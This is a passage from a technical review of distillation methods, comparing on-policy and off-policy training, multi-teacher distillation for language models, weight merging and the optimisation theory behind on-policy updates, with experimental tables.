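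The result also depends on how data is counted. Foster and colleagues count episodes, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states. It proves that a version of DAgger that labels one state per round beats copying when mistakes are easy to repair. Counting labels is more natural when the teacher is a network, since each label takes one pass through it. Noise in the recorded data is another exception. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Sriraman and colleagues that the recorded data needed to match the clean version of a noisy expert can grow exponentially with episode length. An on-policy method avoids this growth if the learner knows how the noise arises.

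### A test on 1,000 grid worlds

Czarnecki and colleagues measured the effect of the data source. They generated 1,000 grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with walls, rewards and exits in random places. The agent started in the centre and could move in four directions. The environment substituted a random direction on 10% of moves, and every move had a 1% chance of ending the episode. The teachers were trained with Q-learning and took a random action 10% of the time. Each student kept a separate set of action probabilities for every state and received 30,000 updates that moved these probabilities towards the teacher's.

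The comparison varied only the policy that chose the moves during distillation. Students that chose their own moves reached the teacher's return in, on average, about a third as many steps as students trained on the teacher's moves, and about a tenth as many as students trained on uniformly random moves. Training on the teacher's moves gave the closest match to the teacher only on the teacher's own routes. Random moves eventually gave the closest match over the whole grid, but took far too long to produce a student that could collect rewards.

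The advantage of student-generated data disappeared as the teacher became more random. A nearly deterministic teacher takes much the same route every time, so its episodes rarely show what to do a few squares off that route. An untrained student constantly wanders off the route, and if it generates the data, it gets the teacher's guidance wherever it ends up. A more random teacher also wanders, so its own episodes already cover many of the squares a student would reach.

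A threefold saving is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which describes how the amount of data needed grows with episode length and allows for constant-factor differences. The grid worlds also probably favour student-generated data more than most tasks do. A student with separate probabilities for each state learns nothing about one square from its neighbour, whereas a neural network can often produce a sensible action in unfamiliar states near the teacher's route. In Spigler's experiments, which used neural networks, student-generated data had only a small advantage.

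### The procedure for language models

The AI company behind Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* published a simple version of the method for language models in 2025. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each finished response in a single pass, which gives its probability for every token that the student chose.
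3. Each token $x_t$ receives the score $\log \pi_T(x_t) - \log \pi_S(x_t)$, where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities given the text so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.4. Averaged over the tokens the student might have picked at that point, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Each score covers one token and leaves out its effect on later ones, which makes it less clear what the student is optimising.

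In one example, the student had to say how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole response a single low score. The method also takes little compute, because the small student does the slow step of generating text, the large teacher only scores the result, and training can use unfinished responses.

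Thinking Machines began with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had already trained on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by continuing to train on teacher-written answers would have taken about 2 million prompts in total. If so, on-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them. These ratios are rough because the 2 million figure is extrapolated from a trend.

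The experiment was modelled on earlier work by the developers of Qwen3, whose results Thinking Machines reproduces:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation, but this comparison does not show that student-written text is better than teacher-written text. The students in both sets of results had also already learned from teacher-written text before this training began.

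### Separating the data source from the loss

Off-policy distillation usually uses forward KL, and on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) tests all four combinations of distillation type and KL direction, each at two learning rates. In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter teacher from Meta's Llama 3 family trained a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

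The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The choice of loss mattered more than who wrote the text. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% regardless of the text's source or the learning rate. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and student-written text worked better.

The update formulas suggest why reverse KL is more fragile. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL pushes the student's score for that token up in proportion to the difference, 0.899. The reverse KL update has the student's own probability as a factor, so the push is only about 0.009, roughly a hundred times smaller. A student trained with reverse KL therefore learns very slowly from a token to which it gives a very low probability, even if the teacher strongly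 prefers that token.

Piskorz and colleagues also tested the claim that training a model on its own text helps it keep its other skills. Scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. They differed only modestly between student-written and teacher-written text. Student-written text had one consistent benefit. In Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target, it gave better results on versions harder than those the student had trained on, with either direction of KL. This advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning.

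The students were small and mostly wrote short solutions. The results are consistent with Foster and colleagues' theory, in which a record of the teacher's outputs can be enough for a student able to fit it, but they are weaker evidence about responses thousands of tokens long.

### Does the student's text have to be new?

In standard on-policy distillation, the student writes new responses throughout training, which takes much of the computing time. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that uses less computing time, called semi-on-policy distillation. Before training, the starting student writes one response to every prompt and the teacher scores them all. The student then trains on this fixed set. The score formula stays the same, and the student's probabilities in it are recalculated at every step.

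The comparison of the two methods used mathematics problems and 17 pairs of students and teachers, whose sizes ranged from 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters. Reusing the old responses gave better results in 14 pairs and cut training time by a factor of up to 11.4. The largest reported lead is 13.6 percentage points, but the standard run in that comparison allowed responses four times as long. With equal limits, the gap for the same pair was 9.5 points at the end of training.

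The outcome depended on how similar the teacher and student were at the start. Zhao and colleagues took each model's 64 most probable tokens at every position in the starting student's responses and measured the overlap between the two lists. In the nine pairs with less than 65% overlap, reused responses led by 0.9 to 13.1 points at the end. In the eight pairs with at least 69% overlap, the difference was small, ranging from 2.6 points in favour of new responses to 1.5 points in favour of reused ones. All nine low-overlap students were Qwen3 models and most of the others were not, so the model family may explain part of the pattern.

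When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's stored responses with teacher-written ones, accuracy fell in both pairs they tested. The student needed to practice on text like its own, even if that text was out of date.

New responses can do harm in low-overlap pairs because they tend to grow longer during training and fall into loops of repeated self-correction, so the teacher has to score text unlike anything it would write. The starting student's responses are usually shorter. Consistent with this explanation, raising the length limit in standard training hurt a low-overlap pair and helped a high-overlap one. Cutting responses short does not fully solve the problem, because training on only the first quarter of each stored response slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, even with more responses to keep the total number of tokens the same.

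### How guidance weakens in long responses

DAgger relies on a teacher that can choose a good action in any state the student reaches. A language model teacher may have had little training on text like a weak student's, and several measurements suggest that its guidance gets worse as the student's text gets longer.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut off student responses of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000.

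They also trained a student with six different limits on response length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. At 500 and 1,000 tokens, the student received too little guidance per response, and at 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable in its later stages. At 15,000 tokens, the student's choices first became erratic at the ends of its responses, and the problem then spread towards the beginning.

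Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, using a student of 1.5 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion. Results improved as the limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and dropped at 39,000.

The teacher's accuracy could fall even if its guidance is good, because a long response that has gone wrong is hard to continue, and even the best next token may rarely rescue it. But Liu and colleagues also found that the teacher's probability for its most likely next token fell steadily as the student's text got longer. This probability stayed much higher on text that the teacher had written itself, so length alone was not the cause. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly flat, $\log \pi_T$ is almost the same for every token, so the score depends mainly on the student's own probabilities and the update contains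 little correction from the teacher.

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a reward when the student chooses a token after which the teacher is more confident about the next one. This keeps the student closer to text that the teacher can judge. The added reward raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2.6 points compared with standard on-policy distillation. On one of them, the 2026 AIME problems, the gain was 4.9 points with responses of up to 39,000 tokens.

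### Which source to use

Teacher-generated data is the only option when only a record of the teacher's behavior is available, and it is safer when a student's mistakes could damage a robot or hurt someone. It is also a sensible default when the record already exists and the student is large enough to fit it, particularly with forward KL.

Training on teacher-written responses is often the right place to start for a student that can't yet do the task. Li and colleagues took a student with no instruction training and trained it on 200,000 teacher-written responses before on-policy distillation. It scored higher throughout than a student that went straight to on-policy distillation. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that such a student's first responses were too weak to reuse, and that new ones worked better. But for students that could already follow instructions, an extra round of training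 on teacher-written text lowered the final accuracy of semi-on-policy distillation. The benefit of starting with teacher-written text seems to depend mainly on whether the student can already produce a reasonable attempt.

Once the student can, student-generated data is most useful when the teacher is nearly deterministic, mistakes are repairable, and querying the teacher takes few resources. A student too small to copy the teacher everywhere may also benefit, since it can concentrate on the states it reaches. For language models, the overlap between the teacher's and student's likely tokens can be checked quickly before training. If the overlap is low, it is better to start by reusing the starting student's responses. If it is high, generating new responses may add a point or two of accuracy but takes much more computing time.

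## How can several specialists be combined into one student?

A student can learn from several teachers, each trained on a different task. The alternative, training one network on all the tasks by reward, worked badly for DQN agents on Atari games. Rusu and colleagues blame interference between the games, differences in reward scale, and the general instability of learning values.

The games interfere with each other because they share most of the network's parameters. An update that improves play in Pong also shifts the Q-values for Breakout, and if the agent then plays Breakout worse, it collects worse experience to learn from. The scale problem comes from the squared-error loss, whose gradient is proportional to the error. A game with returns a hundred times larger can produce updates a hundred times larger, so the network mostly fits that game. DQN clips each reward to between −1 and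 1, but a game that gives a reward every second still has much larger Q-values than one that gives a reward once a minute.

Distillation avoids much of this. The gradient of the KL loss with respect to the student's score for an action is $q(a) - p(a)$, the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The targets are also fixed, because the teachers have finished training. If the teachers play the games, the student's mistakes don't affect the data it learns from. However, the games still compete for the same parameters.

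### Ten Atari games in one network

Rusu and colleagues trained one student on ten DQN teachers. The procedure was much the same as for a single game, except that the teachers took turns playing and each game had its own store of recorded moves. The games shared the layers that process the image, but each had its own small output network, selected by a game label, because different games allow different actions.

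The student had 6.8 million parameters, four times as many as one teacher but 40% of the ten teachers' total. It learned from 34,000 hours of play, about seven times as much per game as the single-game students received. The table gives its scores as a percentage of each teacher's, next to those of the single-game students with 25% of a teacher's parameters.

| Game | One student for ten games | Single-game students |
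|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 155% | 143% |
| Q*bert | 133% | 130% |
| Enduro | 129% | 143% |
| River Raid | 106% | 109% |
| Freeway | 103% | 104% |
| Pong | 100% | 101% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% | 102% |
| Breakout | 71% | 106% |
| Beamrider | 55% | 87% |
| Space Invaders | 32% | 79% |
| Geometric mean | 89.3% | 108% |

A shortage of parameters probably doesn't explain all of the drop in performance. The ten-game network had about 680,000 parameters per game, more than the 428,000 of a single-game student, yet it did far worse in Space Invaders, Beamrider and Breakout. The comparison is rough because the networks also had different layers, but it suggests that distillation reduces interference between games without removing it.

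Rusu and colleagues directly compared distillation with joint training on only three games: Freeway, Pong and Q*bert. A DQN agent that learned all three by reward averaged 83.5% of the single-game teachers' scores. A distilled student with the same architecture averaged 116.9%, or 105.1% when it copied only the teachers' best actions. They tried joint DQN training on ten games only in preliminary runs, where it did no better than chance on most of the games.

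### Matching features as well as actions

In Parisotto and colleagues' Actor-Mimic method, the student plays the games itself and learns from each expert's action probabilities. One network the size of a single expert learned eight games this way and reached expert level in many of them.

Parisotto and colleagues also tried to transfer what the experts' networks had learned about the games. Let $h(s)$ be the activations in the student's last hidden layer, and $h_i(s)$ those of the expert for game $i$. An extra network $f_i$ tries to predict the expert's activations from the student's, and training adds the loss

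$$\left\| f_i(h(s)) - h_i(s) \right\|^2 .$$

The student's activations only have to contain enough information for $f_i$ to reconstruct the expert's activations. They don't have to equal the expert's, which would be impossible with several experts at once. The extra networks aren't needed after training.

Parisotto and colleagues mainly used these features to learn new games. They trained a student on 13 games, removed its output layer, and started ordinary DQN training on seven other games from the remaining weights. Learning was clearly faster in Breakout, Video Pinball and Star Gunner. Breakout and Video Pinball both involve keeping a ball in play, as does Pong, one of the original 13. Results in the other four games were mixed, and the feature loss did not help consistently. A student of several teachers can therefore be a good starting point for a new task, mainly when that task resembles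 an old one.

### A shared policy that learns alongside the specialists

Teh, Bapst and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a different arrangement, Distral, in 2017. It has no finished teachers. Each task $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$, which learns from that task's reward $r_i$, while a shared policy $\pi_0$ learns from all the task policies and also restrains them. Training maximises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left( r_i(s_t,a_t) - c_{\mathrm{KL}} \log\frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} - c_{\mathrm{Ent}} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t) \right)\right].$$

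The term with $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalises a task policy for departing from the shared one, and the term with $c_{\mathrm{Ent}}$ rewards it for spreading probability across actions.

The shared policy appears only in the KL term, so its part of the problem is plain distillation. It minimises the forward KL from the task policies, and the best it can do in any state is to average them, weighted by how often each task leads there. For a task policy, the best response to a given shared policy is

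$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta A_i(s,a)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_{\mathrm{KL}}}{c_{\mathrm{KL}}+c_{\mathrm{Ent}}}, \quad \beta = \frac{1}{c_{\mathrm{KL}}+c_{\mathrm{Ent}}},$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage with the penalties counted as part of the reward. Suppose the shared policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In a state where the task gives no reason to prefer either, the task policy goes left 67% of the time. It favours right only if the advantage of going right is larger by at least $0.69/\beta$. With $\alpha$ below 1, the task policies always follow a flattened version of the shared policy, which helps to stop an early habit from reinforcing itself.

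In a grid world with two rooms joined by a corridor, the shared policy learned to keep moving along the corridor, which many of the tasks required, and the separate task policies determined the destination. In 3D mazes and other simulated environments, Distral generally learned faster and more reliably than actor-critic agents trained by reward on all the tasks. Distral helps the specialists learn from each other but still uses a separate policy for each task at the end, whereas the Atari methods replace the specialists with one network.

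### Multi-teacher distillation for language models

Language model developers face the same problem as the Atari researchers. They want one model that can solve mathematics problems, fix software and follow detailed instructions, and each skill has its own kind of reward. By 2026 several had adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use it.

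Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. They copy the result once per domain and train each copy by reward on that domain alone. The copies can train in parallel, with a different method for each. A mathematics specialist might earn reward for correct answers, and a software specialist for code that passes tests.
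3. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and goes through on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The teacher for each prompt is the specialist in that prompt's domain.

Step 3 usually relies on domain labels to route the prompts. The finished student needs neither labels nor specialists.

A system can compute the divergence from the token the student sampled, from the teacher's top few tokens, or from the whole vocabulary. Using only the top tokens requires a correction. If the loss is the sum of $q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$ over the listed tokens, where $q$ is the student's probability and $p$ the teacher's, its derivative for each token is $\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + 1$. The derivative is zero at $q(v) = p(v)/e$, so the student would learn to give each listed token only 37% of the teacher's probability and move the rest to unlisted tokens. Ma and colleagues add $p(v) - q(v)$ to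 each term, which moves the minimum back to $q(v) = p(v)$.

Using the whole vocabulary requires no correction but produces a lot of data. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to reduce the data sent when training a Korean model with 250 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. For each position, the teacher's machine sends the 4,096 numbers that enter its final layer, which is 48 times less data than the full set of scores. The student's machine then rebuilds the scores from these numbers in small pieces.

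A loss that uses the teacher's whole distribution seems to work better than one that uses only sampled tokens. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, trained the same student with each loss for 50 updates. Its average score on image-and-text benchmarks rose by 0.5 points with sampled tokens and by about 2 points with the whole distribution. Using only the student's 16 most probable tokens worked as well as using the whole vocabulary.

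The main systems differ in other ways too:

| Model | Specialists | Teacher probabilities | Reward during distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | For five domains | Sampled token | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Several | Whole vocabulary | Uncertain |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Whole vocabulary | None |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | 5 | Published loss uses the full KL | None in the published loss |

Solar Open 2's specialists range from mathematics and web search to safety and knowing when not to answer. Upstage leaves out reward when training the student for several reasons. Each specialist has already learned from reward, so adding it again would be largely redundant. Leaving it out also prevents the student from exploiting flaws in the reward. The common way of using reward compares several responses to the same prompt. Without reward, one response per prompt is enough, so the same computing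 budget covers many more prompts. Upstage accepts that the student loses a chance to surpass the specialists, which is why methods such as kickstarting from several teachers keep reward.

Upstage says its method differs from earlier recipes, including those for DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, in using a whole-vocabulary loss and no reward. But Chang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4 as already using the whole vocabulary, and Ma and colleagues give a loss with no reward term. Upstage's claim is therefore weak evidence that either model used reward at this stage.

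KAT-Coder-V2.5, a programming model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, combines specialists in software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. According to KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), purely on-policy training became unstable on long tasks because the student's text drifted away from the kind of text its teacher was trained on. The developers therefore first trained the student on the specialists' responses. During on-policy training, they gave less weight to tokens where the teacher's and student's most probable choices overlapped little, and ignored the rest of a response after a long enough run of such tokens.

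### How well the students match their specialists

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills, using three specialists and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model kept, with the starting student at 0% and the specialist at 100%.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
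|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reward training on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

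MOPD had the best average and the most even results. Its lead is less secure than it looks, because the mathematics specialist scored only 9 points higher than the starting student on the two competition exams used as tests. A one-point change on those exams moves the mathematics figure by 11 percentage points and the average by nearly 4.

MOPD also needed less data in the final stage. It reached the specialists' level in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 examples per domain, while joint reward training needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. These counts exclude the examples used to train the specialists.

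In the full-scale MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, the student matched or slightly beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. It scored 0.8 points below them on software engineering and 2.2 points below them on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

### Well-tuned off-policy distillation

Chang and colleagues cite a study from Apple and Duke University that reached a very different conclusion about the alternatives, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026). Xie and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had not tuned the off-policy methods properly, so they tuned the learning rate of each distillation method separately. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered three agent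 tasks: household chores in a text-based game, online shopping and database queries.

The table gives the share of the specialists' improvement that each method recovered with the largest and smallest Qwen3 models.

| Method | 8B, mixed skills | 8B, agent tasks | 1.7B, mixed skills | 1.7B, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' responses | 98% | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| MOPD | 98% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
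| Best weight merging | 99% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Reward training on all domains together | 102% | 100% | 92% | 102% |

MOPD had no consistent advantage over fine-tuning, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it used 15 times as many GPU-hours on the mixed skills and 23 times as many on the agent tasks. These figures exclude the GPU-hours used to generate the specialists' responses, which a developer can generate once and reuse in many training runs.

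Joint reward training did well here too. The interference that ruined joint DQN training on ten games seems much milder for a language model that can already attempt every task. But Xie and colleagues note that changing the training in one domain may require retuning the whole joint run, whereas a team with separate specialists can replace just one of them.

Fine-tuning's results depended heavily on how it was done. Changing only the learning rate moved the 8-billion-parameter model's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only the specialists' successful responses raised recovery by about 7 percentage points for fine-tuning but by less than 2 for on-policy methods. Identifying the successful responses requires a reward signal, so part of fine-tuning's performance comes from that signal.

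Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning by 5.5 to 34.3 points. When they tuned both methods and filtered the teacher's responses, the lead shrank to between 0.1 and 2.8 points. Only one of the four, *Open-MOPD* (2026), involved several specialists, and there the lead fell from 5.5 points to 0.5. They did not repeat Ma and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning scored low in that study for the same reason.

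These findings fit earlier evidence from single teachers, where the loss function and the tuning often mattered more than who wrote the text. However, MOPD preserved skills outside the specialists' domains slightly better. Scores on those skills fell by an average of 2.5 points with MOPD and 3.6 with fine-tuning, across all the models and both sets of tasks.

### Merging the weights

Weight merging needs no training at all. It works when all the specialists started from the same model, with parameters $\theta_0$. The difference $\theta_d - \theta_0$ between a specialist and this starting point is its task vector, and the merged model is

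$$\theta_{\mathrm{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d c_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_0).$$

The choice of coefficients greatly affects the merged model. Averaging three specialists gives each task vector a coefficient of one third, so the merged model gets only a third of each change. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, averaging kept 33% of the improvement, while task arithmetic, which allows other coefficients, kept 86%.

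Merging also works less well when the specialists' skills overlap and the models are small. Across Xie and colleagues' four models, it recovered 97% of the improvement for the mixed skills but 88% for the agent tasks. The agent specialists had presumably changed many of the same parameters in different ways. Merging takes minutes on a CPU, but testing the candidate coefficients still takes GPU time.

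Chang and colleagues used merging as a starting point for distillation rather than an alternative to it. Their five specialists in image-and-text tasks were all derived from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before any distillation, an equal-weight merge of the specialists averaged 67.6, compared with 58.1 for the original model. With MOPD, the original model took 200 updates to reach 67.7, while the merged model reached 69.8 after 50. That is close to the 70.9 it would score by matching the best specialist in each domain.

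Tuning the merge coefficients by hand on the benchmarks raised the initial score to 68.5 but gave no lasting benefit, since that student also scored 69.8 after 50 updates. On-policy data did help in this experiment. When the merged model was trained on fixed responses from the specialists instead, it scored 1.2 points lower, at 68.6. Most of these runs used a single random seed, though repeat runs in one setting differed by less than 0.1 points.

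Merging can also combine strengths within one domain. The specialist in spatial tasks for robots was the best of the five overall in its domain, but other specialists beat it on two of the four benchmarks. The merged model kept some of the other specialists' strengths, and distillation added more of the spatial specialist's strengths. The student finally scored 57.1, compared with 56.0 for the spatial specialist.

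All of this requires specialists with a common ancestor and architecture. For specialists that started from different versions of a model, Song and Zheng describe a way to transfer only what each one learned. Their method subtracts the teacher's original token scores from its final ones and adds the difference to the student's original scores to set the student's target. If the teacher and student share a starting point, this target is the same as the teacher's policy.

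### Which skills get lost

A student can have a high average score and still lose a skill completely. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained five specialists from one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The medicine, law and tool-use specialists learned from examples, while the finance and instruction-following specialists learned from reward. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the student recovered from different starting points.

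| Specialist | Trained on | MOPD from the original model | After a warm-up on specialists' responses | From an equal-weight merge | With repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Reward | 96% | 75% | 98% | 94% |
| Instruction following | Reward | 93% | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Law | Examples | 25% | 55% | 50% | 78% |
| Tool use | Examples | 4% | 43% | 10% | 104% |
| Medicine | Examples | −4% | 39% | 29% | 63% |

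Plain MOPD transferred both of the skills learned from reward, but almost none of the tool-use or medical skill. The tool-use specialist solved 66.7% of its test tasks, while the student solved only 7.9%. One likely reason is that training on new examples moves a specialist further from its starting model than reward training does. Reward training strengthens responses the model can already produce, so the student may produce them too and get useful guidance. If the student never attempts the specialist's approach, the specialist can't reinforce it. The domains also differ in other ways, so the training method may not be the whole explanation.

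Kim and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last column, alternates distillation with merging. The student starts as an equal-weight merge. After every 25 updates, they run a validation test to find the domains where the student has recovered 60% or less of the specialist's improvement, and add 0.3 times the task vector for each of those domains to the student's weights. Distillation then continues. Average recovery was 87% with this gradual method, 79% when the same total coefficients were used in one merge at the start, and 23% when they were added only at the end, to a student that MOPD had trained from the original model. Distillation seems to be needed to repair the damage each merge does to other skills.

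In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found similar losses at Kuaishou with six specialists that had drifted far from a 35-billion-parameter student. Fine-tuning on the specialists' successful responses recovered 11% of their average improvement over the student, plain MOPD recovered 30%, and the best weight merge recovered 42%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the differences, because the specialists led the student by only 3.6 points on average. But on business tasks for agents, plain MOPD lowered the student's score from 72.9 to 69.3, even though the specialist scored 74.6.

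Part of the problem was that plain MOPD averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives more weight to domains with long responses. Responses averaged 5,400 tokens on the agent tasks and 1,100 on perception. With equal numbers of prompts, the agent tasks would supply about 30% of the training signal and perception 6%. The agent tasks were the ones that got worse, despite their larger share of the loss.

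Liang and colleagues' own method recovered 91% after its main training stage and 97% after a short refinement of the skill that lagged most. The main stage starts from a merged model, weights every specialist equally, and trains on prompts that the specialist solves and the original student doesn't. To limit how far the student drifts, it also uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher on prompts that the original student could already solve. Averaging over tokens instead of weighting specialists equally reduced the main stage's recovery by 31 percentage points, as did removing the extra teacher. Starting from the original student instead of the merged model reduced it by 20 points.

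Equal weighting doesn't always help. When Chang and colleagues removed the balancing mechanisms of *Open-MOPD*, which include equalising each domain's share of tokens, their merged student's score rose from 68.5 to 69.0. Their merge had already brought the student within 5.4 points of every specialist, so there may have been less imbalance to correct.

Restoring one lost skill can damage another. After Liang and colleagues' main training stage, general reasoning was furthest below its specialist, at 96.9% of the specialist's score. Merging that specialist in again and training for ten more updates raised it to 100%, but reasoning about the company's own domain fell from 100.2% to 96.6%. When they also brought back the domain specialist as a teacher, general reasoning reached 99.6% and domain reasoning fell only to 98.9%.

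## What does a student optimise when it learns on its own states?

DAgger, on-policy distillation and its multi-teacher version all train the student on states that it reached itself. These states change as the student learns, but the usual update does not account for this change. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, as a result, the update is generally not the gradient of any function, so it is unclear what the student is optimising overall.

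They write distillation methods as versions of one general update. Some policy $\mu$ acts, and the student's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_t \left(-\nabla \ell_t + \nabla\log\pi_S(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_{i\ge t}\hat r_i\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\ell_t$ is a matching loss that compares the student with the teacher $\pi_T$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat r_i$ is an added reward at step $i$. The matching loss changes what the student does in the current state. The reward term makes actions more probable if high rewards follow them, so it can also steer the student towards some states and away from others. In the table, $H$ is the cross-entropy.

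| Method | Who acts | Matching loss | Added reward | Gradient of a function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher distillation | Teacher | $H(\pi_T,\pi_S)$ | None | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Student | $H(\pi_T,\pi_S)$ | None | No |
| Entropy regularised | Student | None | $\log \pi_T$ of the action taken | Yes |
| N-distill | Student | $H(\pi_T,\pi_S)$ | $-H(\pi_T,\pi_S)$ in the next state | Yes |
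| Expected entropy regularised | Student | $H(\pi_S,\pi_T)$ | $\log \pi_T$ of the next action | Yes |

Every method in the table except teacher distillation can also include the environment's reward. Kickstarting, for example, is on-policy distillation with that reward added.

### Why the usual update is not a gradient

Suppose that a student makes two decisions. The first, controlled by a parameter $x$, takes it into a certain room with probability $p(x)$. The second, controlled by $y$, is what it does in the room. Its mismatch with the teacher costs $\ell_0(x)$ at the door and $\ell_1(y)$ inside, so the average total loss is $\ell_0(x) + p(x)\,\ell_1(y)$. The gradient of this loss and the usual on-policy update are

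$$\text{gradient: } \big(\ell_0' + p'\,\ell_1,\;\; p\,\ell_1'\big) \qquad\quad \text{usual update: } \big(\ell_0',\;\; p\,\ell_1'\big).$$

The usual update leaves out $p'\,\ell_1$, the added loss from entering the room more often. It reduces the student's mistakes inside the room but does not train the student to avoid entering it.

The shortened update isn't the gradient of some other function either. For any smooth function, the rate at which the $x$-component of the gradient changes with $y$ must equal the rate at which the $y$-component changes with $x$. Here the first rate is zero and the second is $p'\,\ell_1'$, which stays nonzero until the student has finished learning what to do in the room. Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem extends this argument to longer episodes. The problem doesn't arise in episodes with only one decision, because the student can't affect which state it faces,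 or in teacher distillation, because the teacher chooses the states.

Some updates work without being gradients, including Q-learning's and the entropy bonus that actor-critic methods commonly use to keep a policy varied. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that on-policy distillation still converges to the teacher's policy if the student has a separate set of parameters for every state, gives every action some probability, and receives no reward. In the example, $x$ moves towards the teacher's choice regardless of $y$, and $y$ does the same at a speed proportional to $p(x)$. How often the student visits a state affects only how fast it learns there. The students in the 1,000 grid worlds met the proof's conditions. Neural networks don't, because they use the same parameters in many states.

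### A student that never settles

With shared parameters and a reward, the student can go round in circles forever. Czarnecki and colleagues construct a game with two moves, each left or right:

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | −1 |
| Left | Right | −2 |
| Right | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | −3 |

The student's first move is right with probability $p$, and its second is left with probability $q$. It can't tell which first move it made, so $q$ is the same after either one. The teacher can tell, and after a first move to the right it favours a second move to the right. The matching loss in that state is $4q-4$. The teacher gives no guidance in any other state.

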